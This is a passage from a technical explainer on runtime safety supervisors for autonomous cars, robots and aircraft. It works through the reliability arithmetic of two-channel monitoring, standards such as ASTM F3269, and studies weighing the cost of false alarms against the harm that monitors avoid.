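The passing score also affects the balance between avoiding collisions and finishing in time. On 34 routes, the usual score of 0.43 led to two collisions and two routes on which the car ran out of time. Raising the score to 0.60 led to one collision and eight time-outs, and raising it to 0.84 led to no collisions and twelve time-outs. Lowering it to 0.01 led to six collisions and four time-outs. These numbers are too small to determine the best score, but they show that a very lenient check can also make the car less likely to finish.

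### More options, but only as good as the model

Planning ahead can avoid dangers that a last-moment rule responds to too late. *Ensuring Safe Autonomy* (Wolf, 2024) describes a car that follows another at the distance required by responsibility-sensitive safety. The car in front changes lanes just before it would hit a broken-down truck. With the earlier figures, both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 22 m. If the front car is 5 m long, the rear car now has a stationary truck 27 m ahead. It travels 10 m before it responds, then brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the truck at 14 m/s (50 km/h). A planner that noticed the truck or the slowing traffic around it could have increased the gap in time.

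Wolf's other example requires a choice between two dangers. A vehicle climbing a rough slope detects an obstacle, and its collision avoidance slows it down. The vehicle then loses its grip, slides and may roll over. It may be better to drive into the obstacle and stop safely further on, as expert drivers sometimes choose to do. A planner that compares risks could make the same choice if it judges the slope and the obstacle correctly.

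That condition is hard to guarantee. With perfect information about the scene, *AutoAgent0* succeeded on 90.3% of routes instead of 83.4%, so perception errors caused a good part of its remaining failures. Schneider and colleagues propose that a machine measure its own uncertainty and become more cautious as that uncertainty rises. But the uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too often, so researchers combine estimates from several moments. Adler wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage every risk.

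Weighing risk during planning also takes time. *AutoAgent0*'s vision-language model took a median of 4.7 s per request, and the simulator was paused during each one. On a real road, a car moving at 15 m/s would travel about 70 m in that time. The developers acknowledge that their results do not show how the system would cope with such a delay, and that a real car would need a separate low-level safety control running throughout.

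Schneider and colleagues likewise keep a simple, conventionally verified layer as the last defence, and hope that the risk-aware layers above it will mean it is rarely needed. They also suggest that these upper layers could adjust the settings of responsibility-sensitive safety to the situation. In the earlier example, that might mean a gap of 22 m on a dry road and 59 m when the brakes grip poorly. This would give the car more freedom than always keeping 59 m, but a wrong estimate of the road surface would then weaken the rule meant to protect against such errors. The planner can instead use the estimate to choose a different route or leave a larger gap than the rule requires, neither of which weakens the rule.

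## Making an on-board supervisor trustworthy

The main objection to self-supervision is that a supervisor may fail at the same time as the main controller, and for the same reason, if they share sensors, software or a model of the world. For example, if the kitchen robot's planner mistakes the hot stove for a worktop, a monitor inside the planner would make the same mistake, whereas an outside observer with different information might notice it.

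To make a joint failure less likely, engineers can put a fully separate monitor on board, with its own sensors and computer. The robot is still independent, but its monitor is cruder, which causes false alarms and limits what the robot can do. For example, a monitor that relies on a heat sensor on the gripper cannot distinguish a plastic bowl from a steel pan, so it has to keep both off the hot plate, and the robot can no longer cook.

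### A suppressed fuel warning

*Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) describes an incident that involved both problems. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London with plenty of fuel on board when two engines flamed out. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between the tanks, and the one the system rated healthier sent the commands. Both had known faults. The computer with the better rating calculated the right commands but could not transmit them, so the tanks feeding those engines ran dry.

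A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could raise an alarm, but the cockpit's warning computer ignored that alarm unless both pumping computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms, because the pumping computers had more sensor data and could determine the fuel levels more accurately. The alarm therefore depended on the health rating of the computers it was meant to check, and that rating was wrong. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

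The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would rather monitor how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. A wrong distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight, and they think monitoring it is unlikely to cause false alarms. If they are right, choosing a better quantity to measure would have reduced both missed dangers and false alarms.

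### The arithmetic of failing together

Engineers call an occasion on which a system has to act to prevent harm a demand. A demand ends badly if the main controller fails and the monitor misses the danger:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{controller fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{controller fails})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the controller fails once in 1,000 demands and the monitor misses 1% of dangers, whether or not the controller has failed. Then

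$$P(\text{harm}) = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

or 1 demand in 100,000. If the monitor misses 30% of the dangers in which the controller fails, the result is 0.001 × 0.30, or 30 in 100,000, which is 30 times worse. A test of the monitor on its own could give a miss rate of 1% in both cases, because the controller's failures are such a small share of all dangers.

The two can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, perhaps because the sun is low, and that the controller and the monitor each fail on 10% of the hard demands and on none of the others. Each fails once in 1,000 demands overall, and multiplying these rates suggests a joint failure once in a million. But both fail on 10% × 10% of the hard demands, which is once in 10,000 demands overall, or a hundred times as often. The general formula adds a term for this:

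$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Here p_A and p_B are the two overall failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances of failure on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands are hard for both. In the example it is 0.000099, which is almost all of the result. Assessors rarely know the covariance. Experiments have repeatedly shown that programs written by separate teams for the same task do not fail independently.

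### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the simpler of two channels is to contain any dangerous design fault. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. It has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so assessors can ask how likely it is to be free of dangerous design faults.

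In this argument, a channel is perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a demand, and let p_B now be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system is safe on any demand if A works or B is perfect.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever A does.
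3. Whether B is imperfect is a fact about its design and is the same for every demand. A hard demand can make A more likely to fail, but it cannot make B's design any worse, so assessors may multiply the two probabilities.

$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

The result holds only if channel B is simple enough, and analysed thoroughly enough, for a claim of perfection to be credible, and if the two channels share as little as possible. A single failure in channel B's final tests refutes the claim, and the developers then have to replace the whole channel. A proof that the software meets its specification supports the claim but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong.

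Some shared weakness always remains, such as a requirement that the developers of both channels misunderstood. Assessors' doubts can be linked too. If they see A fail in testing, they may wonder whether anyone understood the task, and then trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby put all of this into one number, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assume that such a fault always causes failure:

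$$P(\text{system fails on a demand}) \le C + (1 - C)\,P_A\,P_B$$

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the two channels when no common fault exists. With C = 0.00001, P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the bound is about 0.00002, or 1 demand in 50,000. Half of that comes from C. If the developers improved both channels until P_A and P_B were 0.0001, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000. Beyond a certain point, further work on either channel barely lowers the bound unless the common causes are also reduced. British guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends against claiming a probability below 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

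The argument suits a reactor better than a household robot. A circuit that cuts the motors above a set temperature might well be perfect in this sense, but only in how it responds to the temperature it measures. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the match between the monitored quantity and the real danger varies from one occasion to the next, so assessors have to treat it as a matter of reliability. A monitor that must find people or obstacles in sensor data depends heavily on that match.

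### What needless interventions add to the risk

When either of two channels can stop a system, each can also stop it for no reason. Littlewood and Rushby therefore count needless interventions as failures and include them in the total. For a monitor that watches a main controller, the risk per hour is at most

$$c_1\,(M_1 + F_A P_{B1}) + c_2\,(M_2 + F_B P_{B2})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

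- c₁ is the cost of a missed danger, and c₂ is the cost of a needless intervention.
- M₁ and M₂ are the hourly rates of missed dangers and needless interventions caused by parts that the monitor shares with the controller.
- F_A is the controller's hourly rate of dangerous failures.
- P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a danger.
- P_B2 is the probability that it has a fault that could make it intervene needlessly, and F_B is how often it would then do so.

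Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and P_B1 and P_B2 are both 1 in 1,000. Ignoring the shared parts, the system misses a danger at most once in 10 million hours. If a faulty monitor would intervene needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the system does so at most once in a million hours, ten times the limit for missed dangers. At these rates, the two contribute equally to the risk if a needless intervention does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger. A needless pause by a warehouse robot does far less harm than that, but needless hard braking by a car on a motorway might not.

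A monitor that intervenes wrongly can be dangerous, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903 on 12 May 1997. The Airbus A300 was in a series of stalls and rolling quickly. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed, so it triggered a reset. The cockpit displays went blank for a while as the pilots fought to recover. The roll rates were real, and the monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution and that the aircraft needed a more fault-tolerant data connection.

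### When a better controller makes the monitor worse

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), at City, University of London and the University of Florence, tested whether engineers can measure a monitor's miss rate once and keep using the figure as the main controller improves. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions of it at successive stages. The monitor was conventional software that braked for obstacles, using a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The network used other sensors.

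Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The team then replayed every trip with the same driving commands and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before a crash. This showed how many of the crashes the monitor could have prevented. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

| | Second version | Fifth version |
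|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The extra training made the network safer on its own but made the car as a whole more dangerous. The network had apparently learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and those that remained were harder for the monitor to prevent. An engineer who reused the monitor's score from the second version would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic levels.

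Separate sensors did not prevent this, because the monitor's success depends on which mistakes the controller makes. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to test the monitor and controller together after every change to a learned controller. Their cars crashed every few kilometres, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen, but not how common it would be in a mature vehicle. The monitor in the experiment also could not cause a crash by braking needlessly, as a real one might.

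A change of surroundings can mislead assessors in the same way. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) criticises safety claims based on a single accident rate per mile. Suppose a car has one accident per million miles on dry roads and ten on snow. Its overall rate is 1.9 per million miles if snow makes up 10% of its driving, and 3.7 if snow makes up 30%. Popov shows that even a record without accidents can worsen the forecast if it reveals that rare, little-tested conditions are more common than assumed. Assessors also need a separate figure for a monitor's miss rate in each set of conditions.

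### Separate but still on board

Engineers can isolate a supervisor inside the machine. In *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems*, Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino describe and test such a design, which the KARYON project developed for vehicles that cooperate with each other. The design separates complex functions whose timing nobody can guarantee, such as video processing and radio links, from a small safety kernel whose worst-case timing engineers work out in advance. The kernel can run on its own hardware, so that a crash or an overload in the complex functions does not slow it down.

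The kernel mostly intervenes by lowering a function's level of service. For example, a car may follow the vehicle ahead closely only if its sensor data have a validity (a quality score) above 70. If the score falls to 70 or below, or the data arrive late, the kernel switches the function to a simpler mode that keeps a larger gap and needs only basic sensors. The car loses some freedom of action but keeps driving. However, the score comes from the complex side, so isolated hardware will not correct the error if a camera system rates a wrong picture at 90.

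The kernel itself has to finish each round of checks on time. Casimiro and colleagues express this as

$$N \times C_{\text{message}} + C_{\text{check}} \le T$$

where N is the largest number of messages that can arrive in one round, C_message is the longest time needed to process one, C_check is the longest time needed to check all the rules, and T is the length of the round. Suppose that T is 10 ms, the rule check takes 6 ms, and up to 50 messages arrive, each needing 0.05 ms. The total is 8.5 ms, which fits. If a faulty component sends 200 messages, the total is 16 ms and the kernel misses its deadline.

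A hardware observer can detect when the kernel is late or overloaded. It sits on the same reconfigurable chip as the kernel's processor and monitors the electrical signals between the components, counting messages and timing each round. Because it runs no software on the processor, it neither slows the kernel down nor depends on it. However, it cannot check whether the safety rules are right.

Checking 100 simple rules took about 6 ms on this chip and 0.3 ms on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer with a faster processor. The team could not add the observer to the Raspberry Pi, so that version lacked its protection.

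Aircraft engineers draw a similar boundary around learned components. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a design in which a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but monitors and a switch to safe behaviour keep this from affecting safety. The design works only if the monitors detect the unexpected behaviour in time.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

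Certification standards keep a monitor from using learned outputs that nobody can verify, because an error could then spread from the learned software to the part meant to catch it. The ban can make a monitor very cautious. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a conventional lidar program checks a car's learned obstacle detector. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

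$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. The car therefore has a maximum speed at which it can always stop in time. But the program has no information about lanes, so it may bring the car to a full stop for a vehicle parked beside its path.

Synergistic Simplex, which the team presented in May 2026, lets the monitor use lane boundaries from the learned software. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away.

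Whether this preserves the safety guarantee depends on how the borrowed output relates to the obstacle detector:

| Borrowed output | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feeds the obstacle detector nor depends on it, such as lane boundaries | Yes | An error in the detector cannot reach the monitor this way |
| Feeds the obstacle detector, such as a processed image | No | One error could mislead both the detector and the monitor |
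| Depends on the obstacle detector, such as a planned path | No | It would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

The guarantee covers cases in which only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design guarantees anything, but Synergistic Simplex is riskier than the older Perception Simplex. If each error has a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the model by Bansal and colleagues gives a 50% chance of a dangerous command when both functions fail with Perception Simplex, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 75% with no monitor. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes. That is fair, but with Synergistic Simplex, a car that misplaces its lane might also ignore an obstacle for which Perception Simplex would have braked.

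The condition also does not rule out failures with a common cause. Lane detection and obstacle detection can both use the same camera without either using the other's output, so low sun could cause errors in both at once. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the sensors work and that the lane boundaries are correct.

The team tested the designs in a simulator by recording the learned driver's commands on an empty road, then replaying them with an obstacle present, as if the driver had failed to detect it. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver crashed in all ten runs, and both monitored cars stopped every time. When the obstacle was close by in the next lane, no car crashed, but the car with the older monitor completed the route in one run out of ten, compared with seven for the car with the new one. The new monitor therefore restored much of the car's freedom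 of action. However, all the obstacles were stationary and the team injected no lane errors, so the test measured the benefit of the borrowed information but not its added risk.

The monitor can also pass information to the main planner. In a separate simulation, it gave the planner the position of the missed obstacle instead of stopping the car at once. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, because the planner often had time to change lanes. Sharing information in this direction is easier to justify, since the monitor still checks the new plan and brakes if the plan is unsafe.

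### What an assessor checks

For aircraft, an assessor can start from ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM lists as the active edition. ASTM wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft whose main controller does not meet the usual aviation standards. The supervisor's parts (the monitor, the switch, the fallback controllers and a component that checks incoming data) must still meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets.

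The standard requires designers to work out when the supervisor is effective. They list the conditions in which at least one monitor is certain to detect the danger and those in which at least one fallback controller is certain to handle it. The supervisor is effective only in conditions on both lists, and the aircraft may not rely on it in any others. If a drone's monitor works day and night but its emergency landing needs daylight, the supervisor is effective only for daytime flights.

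ASTM also presents the architecture as a way to update the main controller after certification with little new approval work. That seems to contradict Terrosi and colleagues, who want a joint test after every change, but the two positions concern supervisors with different guarantees. If a supervisor prevents every violation within its coverage, whatever the main controller does, a new controller cannot make the aircraft less safe within that coverage. The simulated car's monitor prevented only 54% to 76% of crashes, so its value changed with the controller. An assessor should therefore establish whether the developers have proved that the supervisor prevents every violation within its coverage or have only measured how often it succeeds.

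The standard is less strict about false alarms. Its rules on coverage, timing and failed components are mandatory ("shall"), but it only recommends ("should") setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching, so a supervisor could comply without doing either. It also gives no maximum false-alarm rate.

ASTM allows the supervisor to use unverified data after checking them. For example, the checking component should mark a compass heading of 400 degrees as invalid because no such heading exists. A heading that is wrong by 20 degrees would pass this test, but comparing it with other sensors might reveal the error. A check can also reject a true value because it looks implausible, as happened on Flight 903.

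#### Proof

NASA researchers have built a framework for proving that a supervisor works whatever the main controller does within stated limits, such as a top speed. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, use a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. For a robot that must not hit a wall, the developers would have to prove three statements:

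1. At the start, the robot is clear of the wall, and either the monitor's condition for leaving the main controller in charge holds or the robot has room to brake.
2. Whatever the main controller does between two checks, the robot stays clear of the wall, and if the monitor's condition no longer holds, the robot still has room to brake.
3. From any state with room to brake, the fallback controller keeps the robot clear of the wall for as long as it runs.

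The framework supplies the rest of the proof. The second statement often causes trouble because it depends on how often the monitor checks. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that the statement holds only if the time between checks is no longer than the follower needs to brake from its highest speed to its lowest. For speeds of 5 to 15 m/s and braking at 2 m/s², that is 5 s. Few designers would check so rarely, but the proof turned an unstated assumption into a requirement that an assessor can test. Like Rashid's proofs about the robot beside a person, these proofs do not show that the limits suit the real machine.

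#### Fault injection and timing

Fault injection tests the assumptions behind a proof. The faults that matter most are those in anything the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor, clock, power supply or map. Almost any monitor will do well in a test that disables only the main controller. If a monitor passes ten independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 trials in a row without a failure.

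For timing, an assessor needs to know the longest possible delay. Casimiro and colleagues' figures of 6 ms and 0.3 ms are averages over 100 runs, so they cannot by themselves show that the kernel always meets its deadline. Burns and Littlewood (2010) apply the idea of possible perfection to this problem, with engineers arguing from an analysis of the simpler channel's code that it will never miss a deadline. A monitor that decides in 1 ms is also of little use if its sensor delivers only two readings a second. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

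#### When the supervisor itself fails

ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system detects and handles failures of the supervisor's parts. If a monitor stops running, a simple timer can detect that its regular signal is missing. Detecting a monitor that keeps running but wrongly reports that all is well is much harder, and usually requires a second source of information.

Designers then have to decide what the machine does if its supervisor fails. The F-16's ground-collision system disengages when a subsystem it relies on fails, which makes sense because a pilot is still flying. In a driverless machine, disengaging the supervisor would leave an unverified controller running with nothing to check it. A warehouse robot should stop instead, although every supervisor fault then interrupts its work. A pilotless aircraft needs a fallback controller that can land it without the failed part.

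Casimiro and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee that any corrective action will be adequate if the safety kernel's own design assumptions fail. A ground vehicle may be able to stop safely, but a probe landing on a planet can do very little. They mention the first Moon landing, when the computer raised several overload alarms during the descent and the crew rightly carried on. An uncrewed lander could carry on through an alarm only if its designers had decided beforehand which alarms it may ignore.

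## Measuring false alarms, lost work and harm avoided

A supervisor can be provably reliable and still cause its owner more loss than it prevents. This depends on what the machine would have done without the supervisor, so an assessor needs records of the same tasks done with and without it.

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Dangers caught | Share of dangerous tasks in which the supervisor prevented the harm |
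| Dangers missed | Share of dangerous tasks in which it intervened too late or not at all |
| False alarms | Share of harmless tasks in which it intervened |
| Intervention rate | Share of all tasks, or of all control steps, with an intervention |
| Task success | Share of tasks completed, with and without the supervisor |
| Time lost | Extra time per completed task, including restarts |
| Outside help | How often the machine needs a person, and for how long |

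Task success is the practical counterpart of permissiveness. Outside help is the only measure in the table that directly concerns independence. A supervisor that rarely intervenes can still leave the machine dependent if someone has to restart it in person after every intervention.

Hobbs and colleagues suggest further measures for comparing two supervisors on one machine: how long each is in control, how much it changes the commands, and how large a safe set it leaves. The main controller has to be the same in both tests, because a worse one triggers more interventions under any supervisor.

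An intervention also prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened without it. If a robot stops 30 cm from somebody's hand, nobody can observe whether it would have hit the hand. Engineers can have the supervisor record its decisions without acting on them, as NASA did on its first 61 drone flights. But the supervisor then doesn't prevent any harm, so this is acceptable only where the hazards are virtual or a person is ready to step in.

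### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous tasks and raises a false alarm in 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 tasks, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 1,998 false alarms in the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%$$

The supervisor therefore intervenes about 22 times for each danger it catches. If every intervention loses the same amount of work and every one against a real danger prevents harm, intervening is worthwhile only when that harm is worse than the work lost in 22 interventions. A warehouse robot that loses a minute each time it stops would lose 22 minutes. Preventing an injury easily justifies that loss, but preventing a dropped box may not. If only half of the interventions against real dangers work, the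 robot loses 44 minutes for each harm prevented.

| Change to the example | Interventions per danger caught |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Monitor catches every danger | 21 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 11.5 |
| False alarms fall to 0.2% | 3.1 |
| 1 task in 100 is dangerous | 3.1 |

Even a perfect catch rate hardly changes the result, because nearly all the loss comes from harmless tasks. But an assessor cannot ignore the catch rate, because it determines how many people get hurt.

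The same monitor can look excellent in a test where half of the cases are dangerous, because 98% of its alarms will be real. Assessors therefore have to take the catch rate and the false-alarm rate from the test, then recalculate the share of alarms that would be real using the proportion of dangerous tasks they expect in use. Even those two rates will apply in use only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

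How many false alarms are acceptable depends on how much disruption each one causes. Hobbs and colleagues compare a lift with a fighter jet. A lift door that reopens when nobody is in the way delays its passengers by a few seconds, so designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the door on someone. A jet that pulls up unnecessarily may ruin its mission.

### The same run with and without the intervention

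Researchers can return a simulator to the moment of an alarm and try something else. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) used this method to test monitors for robot arms. Two learned models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms by turning camera images and instructions into movements. The software saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every eight or ten steps.

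The researchers then restored the saved states and continued each one several times with small random disturbances. In some continuations the model carried on, while in others the arm first went through a scripted recovery in which it froze, let go of anything it was holding, backed away and returned control to the model. This produced 128,340 continuations from 1,562 runs. As a check, the researchers restored 3,000 states without changing anything, and every one reproduced the original movement exactly.

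OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on the main set of tasks. Only 14 of these failures included a saved state from which the model, left alone, had at least an even chance of success by the researchers' cautious estimate. The number rose to 34 when the scripted recovery was also available. But in one test with a deliberately weakened controller, the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the intervention that follows it.

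Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues next compared stopping and restarting at every alarm with never intervening. They assigned a penalty of 1 to a restart and 0.1 to the time taken by a typical successful run. One of their monitors raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while. Under OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed. The monitor caught 88% of these failures but interrupted 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded.

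Every failure in the study was a run that reached the time limit of 220 steps, after which the robot had to restart anyway. The monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average, so catching a failure saved only 87 steps, worth about 0.09 restarts. A false alarm discarded a good run. It cost about 1.24 restarts, because the robot had to restart and do the task again. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures. In 1,000 runs,

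$$\text{saved} = 121 \times 0.09 \approx 11 \qquad\qquad \text{lost} = 63 \times 1.24 \approx 78$$

The monitor wasted about 67 restarts in the course of 800 completed tasks, or 0.08 per task. To break even, it would have needed a false-alarm rate no higher than

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d \times \text{saving per caught failure}}{\text{cost per false alarm}} = \frac{0.137}{0.863} \times \frac{0.88 \times 0.09}{1.24} \approx 1\%$$

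where p is the share of runs that fail and d the share of failures caught. Even an ideal detector that identified every failure at the first step could afford false alarms in only 2.8% to 3.3% of good runs with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5.

The monitors passed 61 of 75 standard checks of detection and timing, five for each of 15 combinations of monitor and test set, but none of the 15 combinations was shown to result in smaller losses than never intervening.

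The monitor that detects lack of movement usually raised the alarm too late. Another, which uses the controller's internal activity, ranked failures well, but a threshold chosen for a 5% false-alarm rate produced a 26.5% rate on new runs. A third, based on disagreement between the controller's proposals, interrupted only 2.3% of good runs, but the overall result was still slightly worse than not intervening.

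The standard scores were also inflated. Because every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, a program that only counted steps could separate failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers used only the early part of each run, the lack-of-movement monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every run at step 168 led to much smaller losses than this monitor did.

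Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery, a gentler intervention than a restart, cut the excess cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but on the main tests there was still no demonstrable gain over doing nothing. With the weakened controllers, which failed more often, the monitor that reads internal activity saved money in three of six tests, and its largest gain came where 34% of runs failed.

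The study is good evidence against judging monitors by detection scores alone, but much weaker evidence against intervening for safety, because the failures in its experiments wasted time and harmed nobody. By the same arithmetic, the lack-of-movement monitor would break even if each failure it caught would otherwise have done damage worth about 0.6 restarts, and if the alarm came before the damage. A broken glass could easily do more damage than that. The experiments also covered only two controllers and four kinds of monitor, all in simulation, and the researchers themselves chose how much each outcome counted.

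### A proven limit on false alarms

The threshold that gave 26.5% instead of 5% had been set using earlier runs. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem because it needs no past runs, and it has a proven limit on false alarms.

Their monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function B of the machine's state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. B is high where there is danger, unlike the h of a safety filter, and on average it must not rise from one step to the next. If B has these properties, the chance that the machine ever leaves the safe set is at most B's starting value, so a start at 0.05 means a risk of at most 5%. But a B learned from data may be wrong, or may stop being valid when conditions change.

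The monitor works like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets at each step that B will rise:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \left(1 + \lambda_t\,(B_{t+1} - B_t)\right)$$

M is the gambler's money and λ is the stake, which the monitor must choose before it observes the next value of B. If B is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance that M ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 10, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 10% per run, no matter how often the monitor checks.

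The choice of stakes affects how soon the alarm sounds. Betting the largest stake allowed, 1/B, makes M grow and shrink in proportion to B. Suppose that B falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then climbs to 0.5. A gambler who always bets the maximum ends with 2.5 units, because the early losses cancel much of the later gain. One who bets nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb ends with 10, which triggers the alarm. Cao and colleagues' monitor approximates the second approach by staking nothing when B has recently been falling.

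The limit applies to each run separately, so a robot that makes 1,000 runs could raise 100 false alarms on average. It also concerns only whether B is valid, not whether anything bad is about to happen. In one benchmark, the researchers disturbed a simulated system so that its certificate no longer held. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, yet no run left the safe set. Those alarms were statistically correct, but stopping the system would have prevented no harm.

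The researchers also tested the monitor on π0.5 in simulation. The robot had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They injected six faults, such as turning every sideways command by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. When the monitor raised an alarm, the arm stopped and its brakes locked.

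| 180 runs with faults | Without the stop | With the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Arm left the workspace | 83 | 19 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 |

The monitor raised an alarm in 137 of the runs, stopping the arm about twice for each exit it prevented. After being stopped, most of the arms would have needed a repair or a restart. Some of the 19 remaining exits happened within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm.

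The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault, so it interrupted no normal work in this test. This is encouraging but does not establish a very low false-alarm rate. If there was one normal run from each of the 30 starting positions, a true rate of almost 10% would still be compatible with the result. The team had also chosen a setting that makes early alarms easier, which raises the proven limit from 10% to about 27%. With this setting, 19 of the faulty runs left the workspace, compared with 40 under the ordinary setting.

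The stop lost only two completed tasks, but this is a poor measure of how much work stopping can lose, because the faults had already ruined most of the work. Correcting the controller's commands with data from the faulty runs helped far more than stopping did. With the correction, 101 runs completed the task and one left the workspace.

### Interventions per step and per task

Intervention rates are easy to misread because a rate below half a percent of control steps could still mean an intervention in every run. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for laboratory robots that translates written rules, such as a ban on mixing two chemicals, into checks on the robot's commands. In a simulated laboratory, it intervened in 0.07% to 0.42% of control steps, depending on the task. At a rate of 0.4%, a run of 500 steps, about the length of the pouring runs in one of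 the paper's tests, would average two interventions.

Task success was higher with the supervisor on all 14 tasks, rising from 94.3% to 95.0% for picking up an object and from 33.3% to 46.7% for heating a liquid. The larger gains are uncertain, because results varied by ten percentage points or more between repetitions, and the paper gives the number of runs per task as 30 in one place and 90 in another. However, the supervisor does not appear to have reduced task success.

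The supervisor's effect on safety is harder to judge from these tasks because the supervisor itself recorded the rule violations, 0.2 to 0.6 per run, so there is no matching figure for the robot without it. For a separate pouring test designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, Yang and colleagues replayed all the runs through the same checker afterwards.

| Pouring test | Without supervisor | With supervisor |
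|---|---|---|
| Task success | 10% | 40% |
| Violations per run | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Collisions per run | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Steps with an intervention | – | 3.2% |
| Time per run | 24.1 s | 27.4 s |

This is close to what an assessor needs, including the time lost, about 14%. But the checker uses the same kind of rules as the supervisor, so a danger that nobody wrote a rule for would not count as a violation in either column.

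The gap was large in another test, in which Yang and colleagues replayed 70 dangerous and 30 harmless scenarios. The supervisor caught 41 of the dangerous ones. Of the 29 it missed, 16 required checks that the software lacked, such as tracking the heat from a chemical reaction, so even a perfect translation of the rules would have caught only 54. The supervisor also intervened in 7 of the harmless scenarios, a rate of 23%. In a separate test, with rules from sources that the translation software had not been trained on, false interventions averaged 6.2%. Both rates measure interventions in harmless cases, so they are consistent with the rate of less than 0.5%, which measures interventions in all steps. The lower rate alone would still mislead a buyer about how often the supervisor interrupts harmless work.

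### Auto GCAS and the nuisance budget

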